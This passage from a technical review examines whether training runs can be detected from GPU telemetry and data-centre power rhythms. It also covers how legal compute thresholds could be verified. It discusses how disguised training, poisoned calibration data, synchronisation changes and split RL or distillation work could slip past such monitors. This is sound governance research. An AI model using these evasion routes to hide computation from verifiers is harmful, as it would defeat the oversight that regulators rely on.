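Here $e$ is the strength of the fluctuations in each half-millisecond, and $\bar{e}_{20}(t)$ is its average over the 20 milliseconds around time $t$. If the typical strength is 10 units and the quietest 20 milliseconds average 3, the depth is 0.7. A recording with no quiet spell has a depth close to 0.

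A GPU's signal also drops when it pauses for reasons other than an update. To exclude such pauses, Gargiulo and Kulp check whether more than half of the remaining signal in the dip is below 10 kilohertz. It usually is during an update, while an idle chip produces mostly high-frequency noise. They use this test as a backup for updates so short that they barely affect measurements over the whole five seconds.

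The main detector uses 30 features, none of which depends on the overall strength of the signal. Most describe how the signal's power is divided between frequencies, and the rest describe its rhythm, such as how often quiet and active periods alternate. A model that draws twice as much current in the same pattern therefore produces the same feature values. The detector also doesn't need a ten-megahertz probe, because almost all of the useful signal is below 20 kilohertz. At about 38,000 samples a second, a 256th of the original rate, it was still 94.6% accurate.

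Rahman and Tajdari's counters take one reading a second, so they can only pick up patterns much slower than a dip lasting a small fraction of a second. Two simple measures show how such patterns can carry over between models. The coefficient of variation is the spread of the readings divided by their mean, and the lag-1 autocorrelation compares each reading with the next.

| Power readings (watts) | Mean | Coefficient of variation | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
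|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 300, 200, 300 | 250 | 0.2 | −0.75 |
| 400, 600, 400, 600 | 500 | 0.2 | −0.75 |
| 200, 200, 300, 300 | 250 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The first two jobs have the same rhythm at different power levels. A classifier that relies on the mean would separate them, but one that uses the other two measures would treat them alike. The third job has the same readings as the first in a different order, and only the autocorrelation separates these two. The 28 summary numbers from the MIT challenge couldn't separate them, because they ignore order. Power levels differ between networks, which helps a classifier name a known network but can mislead it when it has to recognise training by a new one.

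The 98.2% may not come mainly from rhythm, though. Rahman and Tajdari's forest was still 98.15% accurate with five-second windows, which gave it only five readings per counter. Five readings can hardly reveal a cycle, so the forest probably relies largely on the levels of power and memory use. This would also explain why forests fitted on a single consumer GPU did badly on data-centre chips, where the levels are completely different. The good results on unseen GPU models suggest that fitting on a wide range of hardware can make up for this.

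Rahman and Tajdari emphasise energy, arguing that an operator who trains can't avoid doing about three times as much computation as inference needs. This holds for a fixed amount of text, but the monitor has no measure of how much text a job has processed. A customer who runs inference on three times as much text could use the same energy as one who trains, so an energy reading alone doesn't identify training.

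They also credit the forest with recognising the traffic between GPUs that share a model. None of the nine counters measures traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs in a server, so the forest can at best detect side effects of that traffic, such as brief drops in power.

The shared signs may look different in very large runs. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure each training recording contained at least one complete weight update. A step in a large run can take longer than five seconds, in which case some windows would contain no update. If many GPUs divide the weights between them, each updates only its own share, so the quiet spell on any one GPU would probably be shorter. But large runs add regular pauses while the GPUs exchange data, and these pauses might be easier to detect than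 the update itself.

### Prompt processing as the hardest case

Prompt processing is harder to tell from training than token generation is, because it is essentially the forward pass of a training step. All of Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings are of prompt processing, with the same batch size as the training recordings of the same model. This makes the 97% accuracy more impressive, since the detector couldn't succeed just by distinguishing heavy from light arithmetic. But it also means the detector had no examples of token generation, which takes up much of the time when a chatbot answers users.

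In his paper on declared workloads, Kimpson fitted forests to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, using 25 features instead of 30 and a much lower sampling rate. On their data, this version was 90.8% accurate, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.891, so it was less accurate than the original. He then tested the forests on his own recordings of a model with 168 million weights, more than 20 times smaller than any model in the fitting data. The GPU was again an H200.

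He fitted two forests. The first learned only from ordinary jobs, and the second also learned from disguised training.

| Kimpson's recordings | Flagged as training by the first forest | Flagged as training by the second forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Token generation | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt processing | 2.4% | 100% |

The first row is the best evidence so far that signs of training carry over to an unfamiliar model, because the model's size, its software and the recording sessions were all new. The second row is also reassuring, because token generation caused little trouble even though memory speed limits both it and the weight update. Presumably the steady pattern of generation differs enough from the weight update, which appears as a short quiet spell between bursts of arithmetic.

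The third row is worrying because the second forest flagged every window of prompt processing from an eighteenth model as training, even though both forests were fitted on data that included 170 examples of prompt processing from 17 other models. Learning to catch disguised training seems to have moved the second forest's decision boundary so far that it classified ordinary prompt processing as training.

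A combined score could have hidden this. Kimpson's recordings contain five times as many windows of token generation as of prompt processing, so the second forest flagged only 16.7% of all serving windows, below the 20% limit he had set for a usable detector. A verifier should therefore check the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of permitted work.

The prompt-processing result comes from a single run of one small model, so neither 2.4% nor 100% is a good estimate for a commercial service. Fitting the detector to more examples of prompt processing may be enough to fix the problem. When Kimpson fitted a forest to his own recordings, including that run, it flagged 4% of the run's windows. But the forest was fitted to those same windows, so the rate on new prompts could be higher.

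Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge a similar gap in their data. Their inference jobs don't include serving many users at once, as commercial chatbots do. In such a service, long and short prompts arrive irregularly, and the GPU alternates between processing prompts and generating tokens. This mixture may be easier to tell from training than a steady stream of prompts is, because it lacks a regular cycle, but confirming that would require recordings from a real service.

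Other difficult negatives are image networks that classify large batches of pictures, and networks in training mode that run the forward pass but skip the backward pass and weight update. Many of these were among the 101 set-ups in Rahman and Tajdari's survey whose arithmetic intensity overlapped with that of training. Rahman and Tajdari don't report the forest's score on those 101 set-ups, which would have made an excellent test. Outside AI, the hardest jobs to distinguish from training are probably loops that happen to have a similar cycle, especially for a detector that looks for that cycle, such as the facility-level one Kimpson and colleagues simulated.

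These results all concern operators who do not try to hide their training. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training in ways the fitting data did not include, detection fell to 43% for the hardest kind of disguise.

### WAVE and timing probes

Rahman and Tajdari compare their detector with *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which they describe as separating families of inference. The code in sept-usc's *Wave* repository on GitHub suggests a somewhat different aim. The program checks claims about a model's size during inference. If a cloud provider promises to serve a model of at least a certain size, the program reads detailed performance counters from the GPU and looks for a smaller model that would fit them. Finding one casts doubt on the promise. The program can also check a claimed maximum size.

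Such a check could complement a training detector, for example by confirming that a permitted service runs the model the operator declared. It can't replace one, because it assumes that the job is inference. Its accuracy therefore isn't comparable with the 98.2%, as Rahman and Tajdari point out.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that an operator with full control of a machine could forge the readings from its built-in counters. In the paper's scheme, a verifier sends the GPU computing puzzles and times the answers, which should arrive late if the chip is busy with other work. A delay can indicate that someone is using the chip, but the scheme doesn't classify the work as training or anything else.

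## Can training be detected from its rhythm in a data centre's power draw?

Kimpson and colleagues based their detector on how large training runs work, whereas the detectors in the last section learned from labelled examples. The GPUs in a large run compute and pause in step, so the power draw of the whole building should rise and fall about once a second. The detector searches a facility's power readings for this rhythm, which requires no catalogue of known networks and no access to the chips. In simulations, it found nearly every large training run whose operator didn't try to hide it. But other loads with a similar rhythm also set it off, and the false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of inference simulated.

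### How regular is a large training run?

The simulated training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of whether AI data centres could make the power grid oscillate. Each run has its own basic rhythm of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz). Computation fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power then drops by about 30% while the GPUs exchange data. Cycle length varies randomly by about 10%. Ko and Zhu took these values from published studies of GPUs and from grid reports of oscillations near 1 Hz, because operators haven't released measurements from the newest sites.

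Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift. Every GPU has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours.

Measurements from real clusters suggest that the rhythm exists but is often too slow for the detector, which searches only from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz and so excludes cycles longer than 3.3 seconds. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports readings from a large production job in which most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. It also reports that drops in power can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives one to ten seconds as the usual cycle length.

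Such a run might still show up through its harmonics, which are extra rhythms at whole-number multiples of the basic frequency. Harmonics are strong when power switches abruptly between two levels. By Chaudhary and colleagues' formula, if computation fills 80% of the cycle, the harmonic at twice the basic frequency is 81% as strong as the basic rhythm. A five-second cycle (0.2 Hz) would therefore also produce a rhythm at 0.4 Hz, which is inside the search range. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test runs this slow.

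### The two hypotheses

The detector has to distinguish a site running the inference that its operator declared (the null hypothesis) from one where a large training run has replaced that inference (the alternative). In both cases, the main job accounts for 90% of peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector should therefore flag a training run that dominates the site and ignore the small ones.

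Ko and Zhu didn't model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of it. It has a steady load at half of peak power, large random fluctuations spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and short pulses for incoming prompts. The pulses last a tenth of a second and arrive every 12.5 seconds on average, so prompt processing takes up less than 1% of the time, which seems low. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a paper on simulating inference power use, reports that prompt processing drives GPUs to 80–90% of their rated power and often shares a batch with token generation. The null hypothesis therefore contains very little of the work that single-GPU detectors most easily mistake for training.

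### Following a rhythm that drifts

The detector works on five minutes of power readings at a time:

1. Subtract the average and cut the readings into 36 overlapping frames. Each frame lasts 16 seconds and starts 8 seconds after the previous one.
2. Compute the spectrum of each frame, which shows how strong the fluctuations are at each frequency. With 16-second frames, the search range divides into 23 frequency bins, each 0.0625 Hz wide.
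3. Divide the strength of each bin by the median of the 23 bins in the same frame, and take the natural logarithm. The result, called the contrast, is 0 for a typical bin and about 2.3 for one ten times as strong.
4. Find the best path through the frames, choosing one bin per frame. A path gains the contrast of every bin it passes through and loses one point for every bin it moves up or down between frames.
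5. Report training if the path's average score per frame is above a threshold.

If $L(k, j)$ is the contrast of bin $k$ in frame $j$, and $k_j$ is the bin that the path uses in frame $j$, the score is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\,\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(k_j, j) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of frames and $\lambda$, the penalty per bin, is 1. Here is an invented example with three frames and three bins:

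| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8125 Hz | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.875 Hz | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.9375 Hz | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

A path that stays at 0.875 Hz scores (0.1 + 2.4 + 2.6)/3, or 1.7. A path that starts at 0.8125 Hz and then moves up one bin scores higher despite the penalty for moving, at (2.5 + 2.4 + 2.6 − 1)/3, or about 2.2. In random noise, the strong bins are scattered, and the penalties for jumping between them cancel most of the gain.

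There are $23^{36}$ possible paths, far too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm avoids checking them all by moving from frame to frame and storing only the best path to each bin. Sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use it for similar searches.

Even pure noise has a best path, so the threshold matters a great deal. Kimpson and colleagues set it at about 0.91 to give a false-alarm rate of 1% on traces simulated under the null hypothesis. One inference trace they show scored 0.73.

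They used 200 null traces for this, and the threshold lets at most two of them through. With so few traces, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%, even if real inference behaved exactly like the simulation. (For a separate test on day-long runs, they used 5,000 null windows.)

### Results when nobody is hiding

Kimpson and colleagues compared the tracker with a simpler method that looks for one sharp peak in the spectrum of the whole trace. The table shows each method's detection rate as the drift increases. Drift here is the standard deviation of the run's frequency.

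| Drift | Path tracker | Search for a fixed peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 0.8 Hz | 99% | – |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | – |

Drift spreads the peak over many frequencies, so the simpler method soon fails to detect it. Ordinary hardware trouble could cause this, since a 10% slowdown moves a 1 Hz rhythm by 0.1 Hz. Another standard test, which needs an almost perfectly regular rhythm, never detected more than 3% of runs. The random 10% variation between cycles was already enough to make it fail.

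All of these traces are simulated. The training traces always have a rhythm and the inference traces never do, so the results mainly show that the tracker can follow a drifting rhythm. They can't show that training and inference are as easy to tell apart in real data centres. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test real multi-GPU training with an external meter but don't have the equipment yet. They have measured one A100 GPU, where the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, presumably because a lone GPU never has to wait for others.

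The simulation may be too cautious in assuming that power drops by only 30%. *EasyRider* gives the example of a 50,000-GPU job whose power draw might fall from 35 to 7 megawatts whenever the GPUs communicate.

### What kind of meter is needed?

The meter can be quite simple. Detection stayed above 90% if the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading was a one-second average, because a 1 Hz rhythm completes a full cycle in that time and its highs and lows cancel out. The wiring between the GPUs and the meter must also let the rhythm through. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated wiring that removed 90–100% of the signal around 1.0–1.2 Hz, they detected only 45–63% of runs.

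Many grid operators already have suitable meters. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a PNNL report by Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), describes phasor measurement units, which usually report 30 to 120 times a second and track slow oscillations well. The older control systems that utilities use update only every one to five seconds, which is too slow.

Two readings a second is enough only because of aliasing, which makes a rhythm too fast for the meter appear as a slower one. A 1.3 Hz rhythm appears at 0.7 Hz, where the tracker finds it. A meter that filters out fast rhythms to prevent aliasing would need to take about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

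Aliasing can also move unrelated oscillations into the search range. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a cryptocurrency mine in Texas whose power oscillated at about 23 Hz, but a meter taking 30 readings a second showed the oscillation at 7.5 Hz and half its true size. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of how data centres behave on the grid, mentions a two-hour oscillation at 14.7–14.8 Hz from backup power units. With two instantaneous readings a second, 14.7 Hz would appear as 0.7 Hz, which is within the detector's search range. Averaging each reading over half a second would shrink the oscillation to about 4% of its size, so a verifier would want some averaging or a faster meter.

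Honest operators may also smooth out the rhythm to protect the grid. Chatterjee and colleagues list limits that utilities have proposed, such as 25 megawatts for oscillations faster than 0.1 Hz. The 28-megawatt swing in the *EasyRider* example would break that limit. *EasyRider* proposes rack batteries that would make the load look almost steady from outside. Choukse and colleagues describe a feature of NVIDIA's GB200 chips that keeps power from falling below a set floor. Since the floor can't exceed 90% of rated power and short peaks reach 110%, some of the rhythm should remain. If the operator uses batteries, the verifier would probably have to put a meter between the batteries and the GPUs.

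### A year of rhythms from one real site

*Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) has the best public long-term data on such rhythms. It examines about a year of grid readings from a 100-megawatt data centre supplied by Dominion Energy, a US utility. The site's load swung by 10–15 megawatts. Grid operators at first suspected that a power-line failure had made the grid unstable, but the readings showed the same rhythm before the failure.

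The rhythm also changed over the year. It was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 Hz for a while about a year later, but the most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, which is below the detector's range. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

This is partly encouraging, because it shows that a grid meter outside the building can pick up a computing rhythm. But Mishra and colleagues don't identify the workload. The tracker would probably have flagged the site at 0.7 and 0.4 Hz, and a verifier still wouldn't have known whether training was the cause.

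### Other loads with the same rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also face the open-world problem. They don't need examples of every kind of training, but they do need to know what else the site might be running. The 1% false-alarm rate assumes that a site that isn't training is running inference with no rhythm. If it instead runs another workload with a steady rhythm, the false-alarm rate for that site could be close to 100%.

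The researchers checked this with simulated loads and three classifiers that use more information than the tracker does. Two combine the tracker's score with other measures of rhythm, and the third is a random forest that uses the shape of the power trace. The loads included the ordinary computing loop and the discarded updates from the first section, inference requests arriving in regular waves, and a cycling power controller. Each classifier flagged each load at least 97% of the time. The researchers made several of the loads by slightly altering the simulated training, so the high rates aren't surprising. The results show what would happen at a site with such a load, but not how many sites have one.

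**Power management.** The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured had its own rhythm at 0.31–0.45 Hz, which its power-control circuit produced whenever the load varied. They expect this rhythm to matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers aren't synchronised. Across 10,000 GPUs, independent swings add up to only about 100 times one GPU's swing, while synchronised swings from training add up to 10,000 times.

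That would help to distinguish the controllers from training, but a false alarm happens when there is no large training run. The controllers' fluctuations then only have to stand out against those of inference, which are also mostly independent and partly cancel in the same way. The controllers could therefore stand out about as clearly in the power draw of a whole building as in that of a single GPU.

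In batch inference, an operator might run a model over millions of stored documents, repeating forward passes of nearly the same length. Some chatbot services also process prompts on separate GPUs, whose power draw could become regular when there is always a queue. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) includes recordings from servers of this kind, some with fixed-length prompts and some with realistic lengths. Running the tracker on these recordings would be a useful first check, though each server used only one GPU.

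Like AI training, many scientific simulations divide their work among thousands of processors that compute, exchange results and repeat. If a cycle takes about a second, the power trace could look much like that of training. Cooling and power equipment seem less likely to be confused with training, since Chaudhary and colleagues place cooling below 0.1 Hz and power-converter oscillations above 10 Hz.

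Permitted fine-tuning is a form of training, so its power draw also has the rhythm. Ko and Zhu put the frequency at 0.3–0.7 Hz, with power drops of about 80%. In the simulated site, each fine-tuning job uses only 1.25% of peak power and hardly affects the score. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the job's rhythm is about 300 times weaker than the inference noise at the same frequency.

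A real site might have less noise than Kimpson and colleagues simulated. They modelled inference as a single system with large fluctuations, as a deliberately hard test. A large service would run many copies of its model, and with a few thousand independent copies the noise would fall well below the fine-tuning rhythm. A permitted job using about 1% of the site's power could then set off the alarm. The score can't prevent this, because dividing by the median removes all information about the size of the swings.

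The detector could also miss training that lacks the rhythm. In the same tests, the three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of simulated runs whose GPUs were poorly synchronised. Choukse and colleagues encourage developers to try less synchronised training because it would strain the grid less, so the rhythm may weaken even if nobody is trying to avoid detection.

### Can a verifier adjust the detector to each site?

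Gravitational-wave detectors also produce steady signals of their own at certain frequencies, so researchers keep a list of these and discard any candidate signal that matches one. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could do the same for each data centre, if it had enough access to study the hardware.

This seems reasonable for something like the A100's power controller, but ignoring 0.31–0.45 Hz would give up a tenth of the search range, and the detector might miss a training run in that band. A list of the rhythms that customers' jobs produce would be much harder to maintain. At the Dominion site, the 0.4 Hz pattern first appeared nearly a year after the site opened.

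The verifier could also set the threshold using power readings from the site itself, recorded while no large training was running. This would replace the simulated inference with real inference, but someone would have to confirm that the recordings contain no such training, which is what the detector was meant to determine. A day of recordings has 288 five-minute windows, so with a 1% threshold, three windows of unnoticed training (15 minutes) would raise the threshold into the range of scores that training produces.

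Harmless work can do the same. If the recordings include a batch job with a strong rhythm, the threshold has to rise until that job passes, and training with a similar score will pass too. Kimpson saw a similar effect in his measurements of a single GPU. When he used idle periods to set the threshold but left them out of the data used to fit the detector, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 training episodes in the test. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so checking for false alarms would not have revealed the failure.

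The recordings also need to cover more than one day. In another of Kimpson's checks, a detector based on about four minutes of token generation flagged 29% of the token generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same session. A whole building would probably vary more from day to day than one GPU running one small model, although a detector that looks only for rhythm may be less sensitive to that variation.

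Kimpson and colleagues mention that a verifier could set the threshold without any recordings by generating artificial traces from each new trace. This could show that a rhythm is too strong to be chance, but not what produces it. With any method, the verifier should sometimes run a known training job to check that the detector still responds. Kimpson's faulty single-GPU detector flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, so one such test would have exposed it.

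## Can a detector tell a large training run from a small one?

A detector alone can't tell a large training run from a small one. Most of the detectors described so far label a few seconds of work on one chip, while laws on AI training apply above a threshold for total operations, counted over weeks and across thousands of chips. To calculate that total from the labels, a verifier needs records that telemetry doesn't contain, such as which GPUs worked on the same model and who rented them.

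### Where the lines are

The laws measure training by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications, often called FLOPs) it takes. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk by default. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari explains.

US rules mostly set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, US bills took this figure from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSIS also notes that the EU can designate smaller models directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's RAISE Act covers models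 trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the start dates of this law and two similar ones, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

| Rule | Training operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | In force |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
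| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposed framework | Above 10²⁵, plus a test of revenue or spending | Proposed in June 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |

Anthropic (2026) would limit its proposed rules to developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. By October, a draft federal bill with a 10²⁵ threshold was circulating in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that this threshold would burden small companies.

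Ansari describes treaty proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Under one proposal, chips would halt automatically after a set number of operations. Some newer ideas don't depend on the size of a single run. A proposed second version of New York's law could limit the computing resources AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

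### How much GPU time is 10²⁶ operations?

Assume that each GPU performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is about 40% of the peak speed of an H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre chip, for 16-bit arithmetic. Then

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{11}\ \text{GPU-seconds} \approx 69\ \text{million GPU-hours}$$

On 100,000 GPUs, that takes 29 days.

| Number of GPUs | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
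|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A five-second recording of one GPU covers about one fifty-billionth of a 10²⁶-operation training run. Rahman and Tajdari's entire collection of 117 GPU-hours would come to less than 2×10²⁰ operations at this speed, about 600,000 times fewer than in such a run. The evidence on training detection therefore comes from jobs far below any legal threshold.

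The same arithmetic gives a filter that needs no classifier. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would need about 28 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, or about 14 million with 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. A customer who has rented fewer than 14 million H100-hours can't have reached that total on those chips. Cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, so they could rule out nearly all their customers this way and examine only the rest.

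### From labels to a total

For the remaining customers, the verifier has to add up the jobs that belong to one model:

$$C \approx \sum_i n_i\,t_i\,F_i\,u_i$$

For each job $i$, $n_i$ is the number of GPUs, $t_i$ the time in seconds, $F_i$ the peak speed of each GPU, and $u_i$ the share of that speed the job achieved.

Suppose a detector correctly flags two jobs on H100s running at 40% of peak speed. The first uses 60,000 GPUs for 25 days, or 5.2×10²⁵ operations, and the second uses 80,000 GPUs for 20 days, or 5.5×10²⁵ operations. The telemetry could look the same whether the second job continued training the first model or trained a different one. If it continued training the first model, the total is 1.07×10²⁶ operations and the US rules apply. If it trained a different model, neither model reaches the threshold for those rules.

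A cloud provider knows which GPUs are working on the same job because it assigned them and has records of how the network connects them. If the developer owns the cluster, the developer has those records. An outside verifier might be able to group GPUs whose power drops at the same moments. This would probably require readings much more often than once a second, and nobody appears to have tested it on a large cluster.

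The facility-level detector of Kimpson and colleagues avoids the grouping problem by assuming that one job dominates the site, but it can't measure that job's size. Detection depends only on the signal's strength relative to the meter's noise, so the researchers set the simulated site's peak power at 850 watts, the level of a single accelerator board. An alarm would therefore mean that a synchronised job probably dominates the site. To estimate the job's size, the verifier would still need to know how many chips the site has.

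GPU telemetry alone may not show which jobs continue the same training run. Large runs stop when hardware fails and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Similar memory use and timing patterns before and after a gap would suggest a restart, but a new model of the same design could produce the same readings. Developers may also resume training an older model months later. To confirm that two jobs belong to the same run, a verifier would need records of which checkpoint each job loaded.

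Jobs at different providers are harder to link. Ansari points out that each provider's records cover only its own customers and leave out computers those customers own. He describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. This would work well within one provider, but across providers somebody would have to combine the totals and check that two accounts belong to the same customer.

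**How many operations did each GPU perform?** Multiplying the GPU's running time by its peak speed gives an upper limit, which is 2.5 times the true count for a run at 40% of peak. The utilisation reading from NVML doesn't correct this, because it measures the share of time the GPU was running any program, regardless of how much arithmetic the program did. H100s have counters that track operations directly. Ansari considers these the cheapest starting point for a compute meter but weak against a dishonest operator, because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them. A tamper-resistant meter would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

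Even an exact count of operations may not be the count the law requires. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chip does about a third more work than the training method needs, so a run that needs 7.5×10²⁵ operations would perform about 10²⁶. The law has to specify which number applies to runs near its threshold.

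### What an energy reading can rule out

Every operation uses energy, and a verifier can measure energy with a meter that the operator doesn't control. But the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a second paper from the team behind the facility-level detector, examines how much this matters. It assumes that the operator really ran the work it declared and that the meter is exact, then calculates how much undeclared computation would still be consistent with the reading.

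The total energy has three parts:

$$E = r_d\,C_d + r_u\,C_u + E_0$$

$C_d$ and $C_u$ are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, $r_d$ and $r_u$ are their average energy per operation, and $E_0$ is overhead such as idle power and cooling. The verifier knows $E$ and $C_d$, but knows $r_d$, $r_u$ and $E_0$ only within a range. A high energy reading could therefore come from declared work that used a lot of energy, or from declared work that used less plus something else.

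The largest undeclared amount that fits the energy reading, as a share of what the machine could do in the same period, is

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_u} + \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_u\,C_{\max}}$$

Here $h$ is the share of the machine's capacity $C_{\max}$ that the declared work uses, $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the upper and lower limits on its energy per operation, $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty in the overhead, and $r_u$ is the least energy an undeclared operation can use. Undeclared work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, so the final bound, $\beta$, is the smaller of the energy limit and this time limit.

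The researchers measured these quantities on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Declared 16-bit matrix multiplication cost 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, the cheapest operation cost about 0.51, and the overhead was uncertain by 41 watts. The bound is weakest when declared work uses 42% of capacity. The first term is then 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51, or about 0.90, and the overhead adds about 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The meter alone can't rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations and the chip performs 8-bit ones faster.)

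This is a ceiling that assumes the worst about every unknown at once, so the true figure may be lower. An experiment on another A100 showed that it is at least 0.41. Additional information can tighten the ceiling considerably:

| What the verifier knows, cumulatively | Bound $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| The energy reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| What the declared work costs, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
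| That undeclared operations cost at least as much as those in a real language-model layer | 0.071 |
| That the chip was in active use throughout | 0.059 |

The drop to 0.34 requires knowing the chip's clock speed, and no method of independently checking the clock speed is ready for use. Without this information, the bound stays at about 1. The drop also assumes that the verifier's hardware closely matches the operator's. The researchers found differences of only 2–3% between A100s but did not compare different GPU models. The drop to 0.071 relies on two configurations of a layer from one small model, so 0.071 isn't a general minimum for useful work.

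The bound does not yet cover a whole data centre. As a very rough illustration, 100,000 H100s could perform at most about 2.5×10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If the same fractions applied, 0.41 of that would be 10²⁶ operations and 0.059 would be about 1.5×10²⁵. Under the best conditions, an energy meter could then rule out an undeclared run at the US threshold, but not one at the EU threshold.

The calculation also treats all undeclared operations alike, whether or not they train a model, so energy readings would complement a training detector. The readings would limit the amount of hidden work, and the detector would identify its type.

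### Is this still training?

Even if a verifier could measure a run's size exactly, some work lies on the border of what counts as training.

A detector should flag fine-tuning, but the size of a fine-tuning job is weak evidence of how much computation the model has used in total. A fine-tuning job of 10²³ operations takes 1,000 GPUs about three days. California's SB 53 counts the operations in a model's original training plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A job this small could therefore push a model over the law's threshold, or be run on a model that passed it long before on another company's chips.

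Reinforcement learning is a more awkward problem for detectors because it mixes inference with training. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which takes about two operations per weight for each token, compared with about six for training on that token.

Suppose a developer generates four answers for every one it uses to update the weights. For each token used in training, generation takes eight operations per weight and training takes six, so generation accounts for 57% of the operations. Generation tends to use the chip less efficiently. If it runs at 10% of peak speed and training runs at 40%, generation takes 84% of the GPU time. Developers can run the two on separate GPUs. A perfect detector would then correctly label most of the GPUs as inference, because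 no weights change on them, even though their work is part of making the model.

This can make a training run that exceeds the threshold appear to fall below it. If a developer spends 7×10²⁵ operations on initial training and 5×10²⁵ on reinforcement learning with the same split, the total is 1.2×10²⁶, but counting only the work that looks like training gives about 9.1×10²⁵. A verifier could perhaps find the missing part by looking for new weights arriving regularly at the GPUs that generate answers, but that requires network records as well as GPU telemetry.

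Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If a teacher with one trillion weights generates ten trillion tokens, that takes about 2×10²⁵ operations of inference. Training a student with 50 billion weights on the same text takes only 3×10²⁴. The student's training is well below the EU line, but the two together are above it. An introductory recital of the AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count towards the total, so the teacher's inference probably counts too. In telemetry, that inference would look like any other large batch, and it may have happened months earlier at a different provider.

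None of these totals include ordinary inference after release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews threshold rules in the EU, the US and the UK and finds that none attaches duties to inference. Ansari argues that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. Even a perfectly accurate training detector would miss this extra computation, because it happens during inference.

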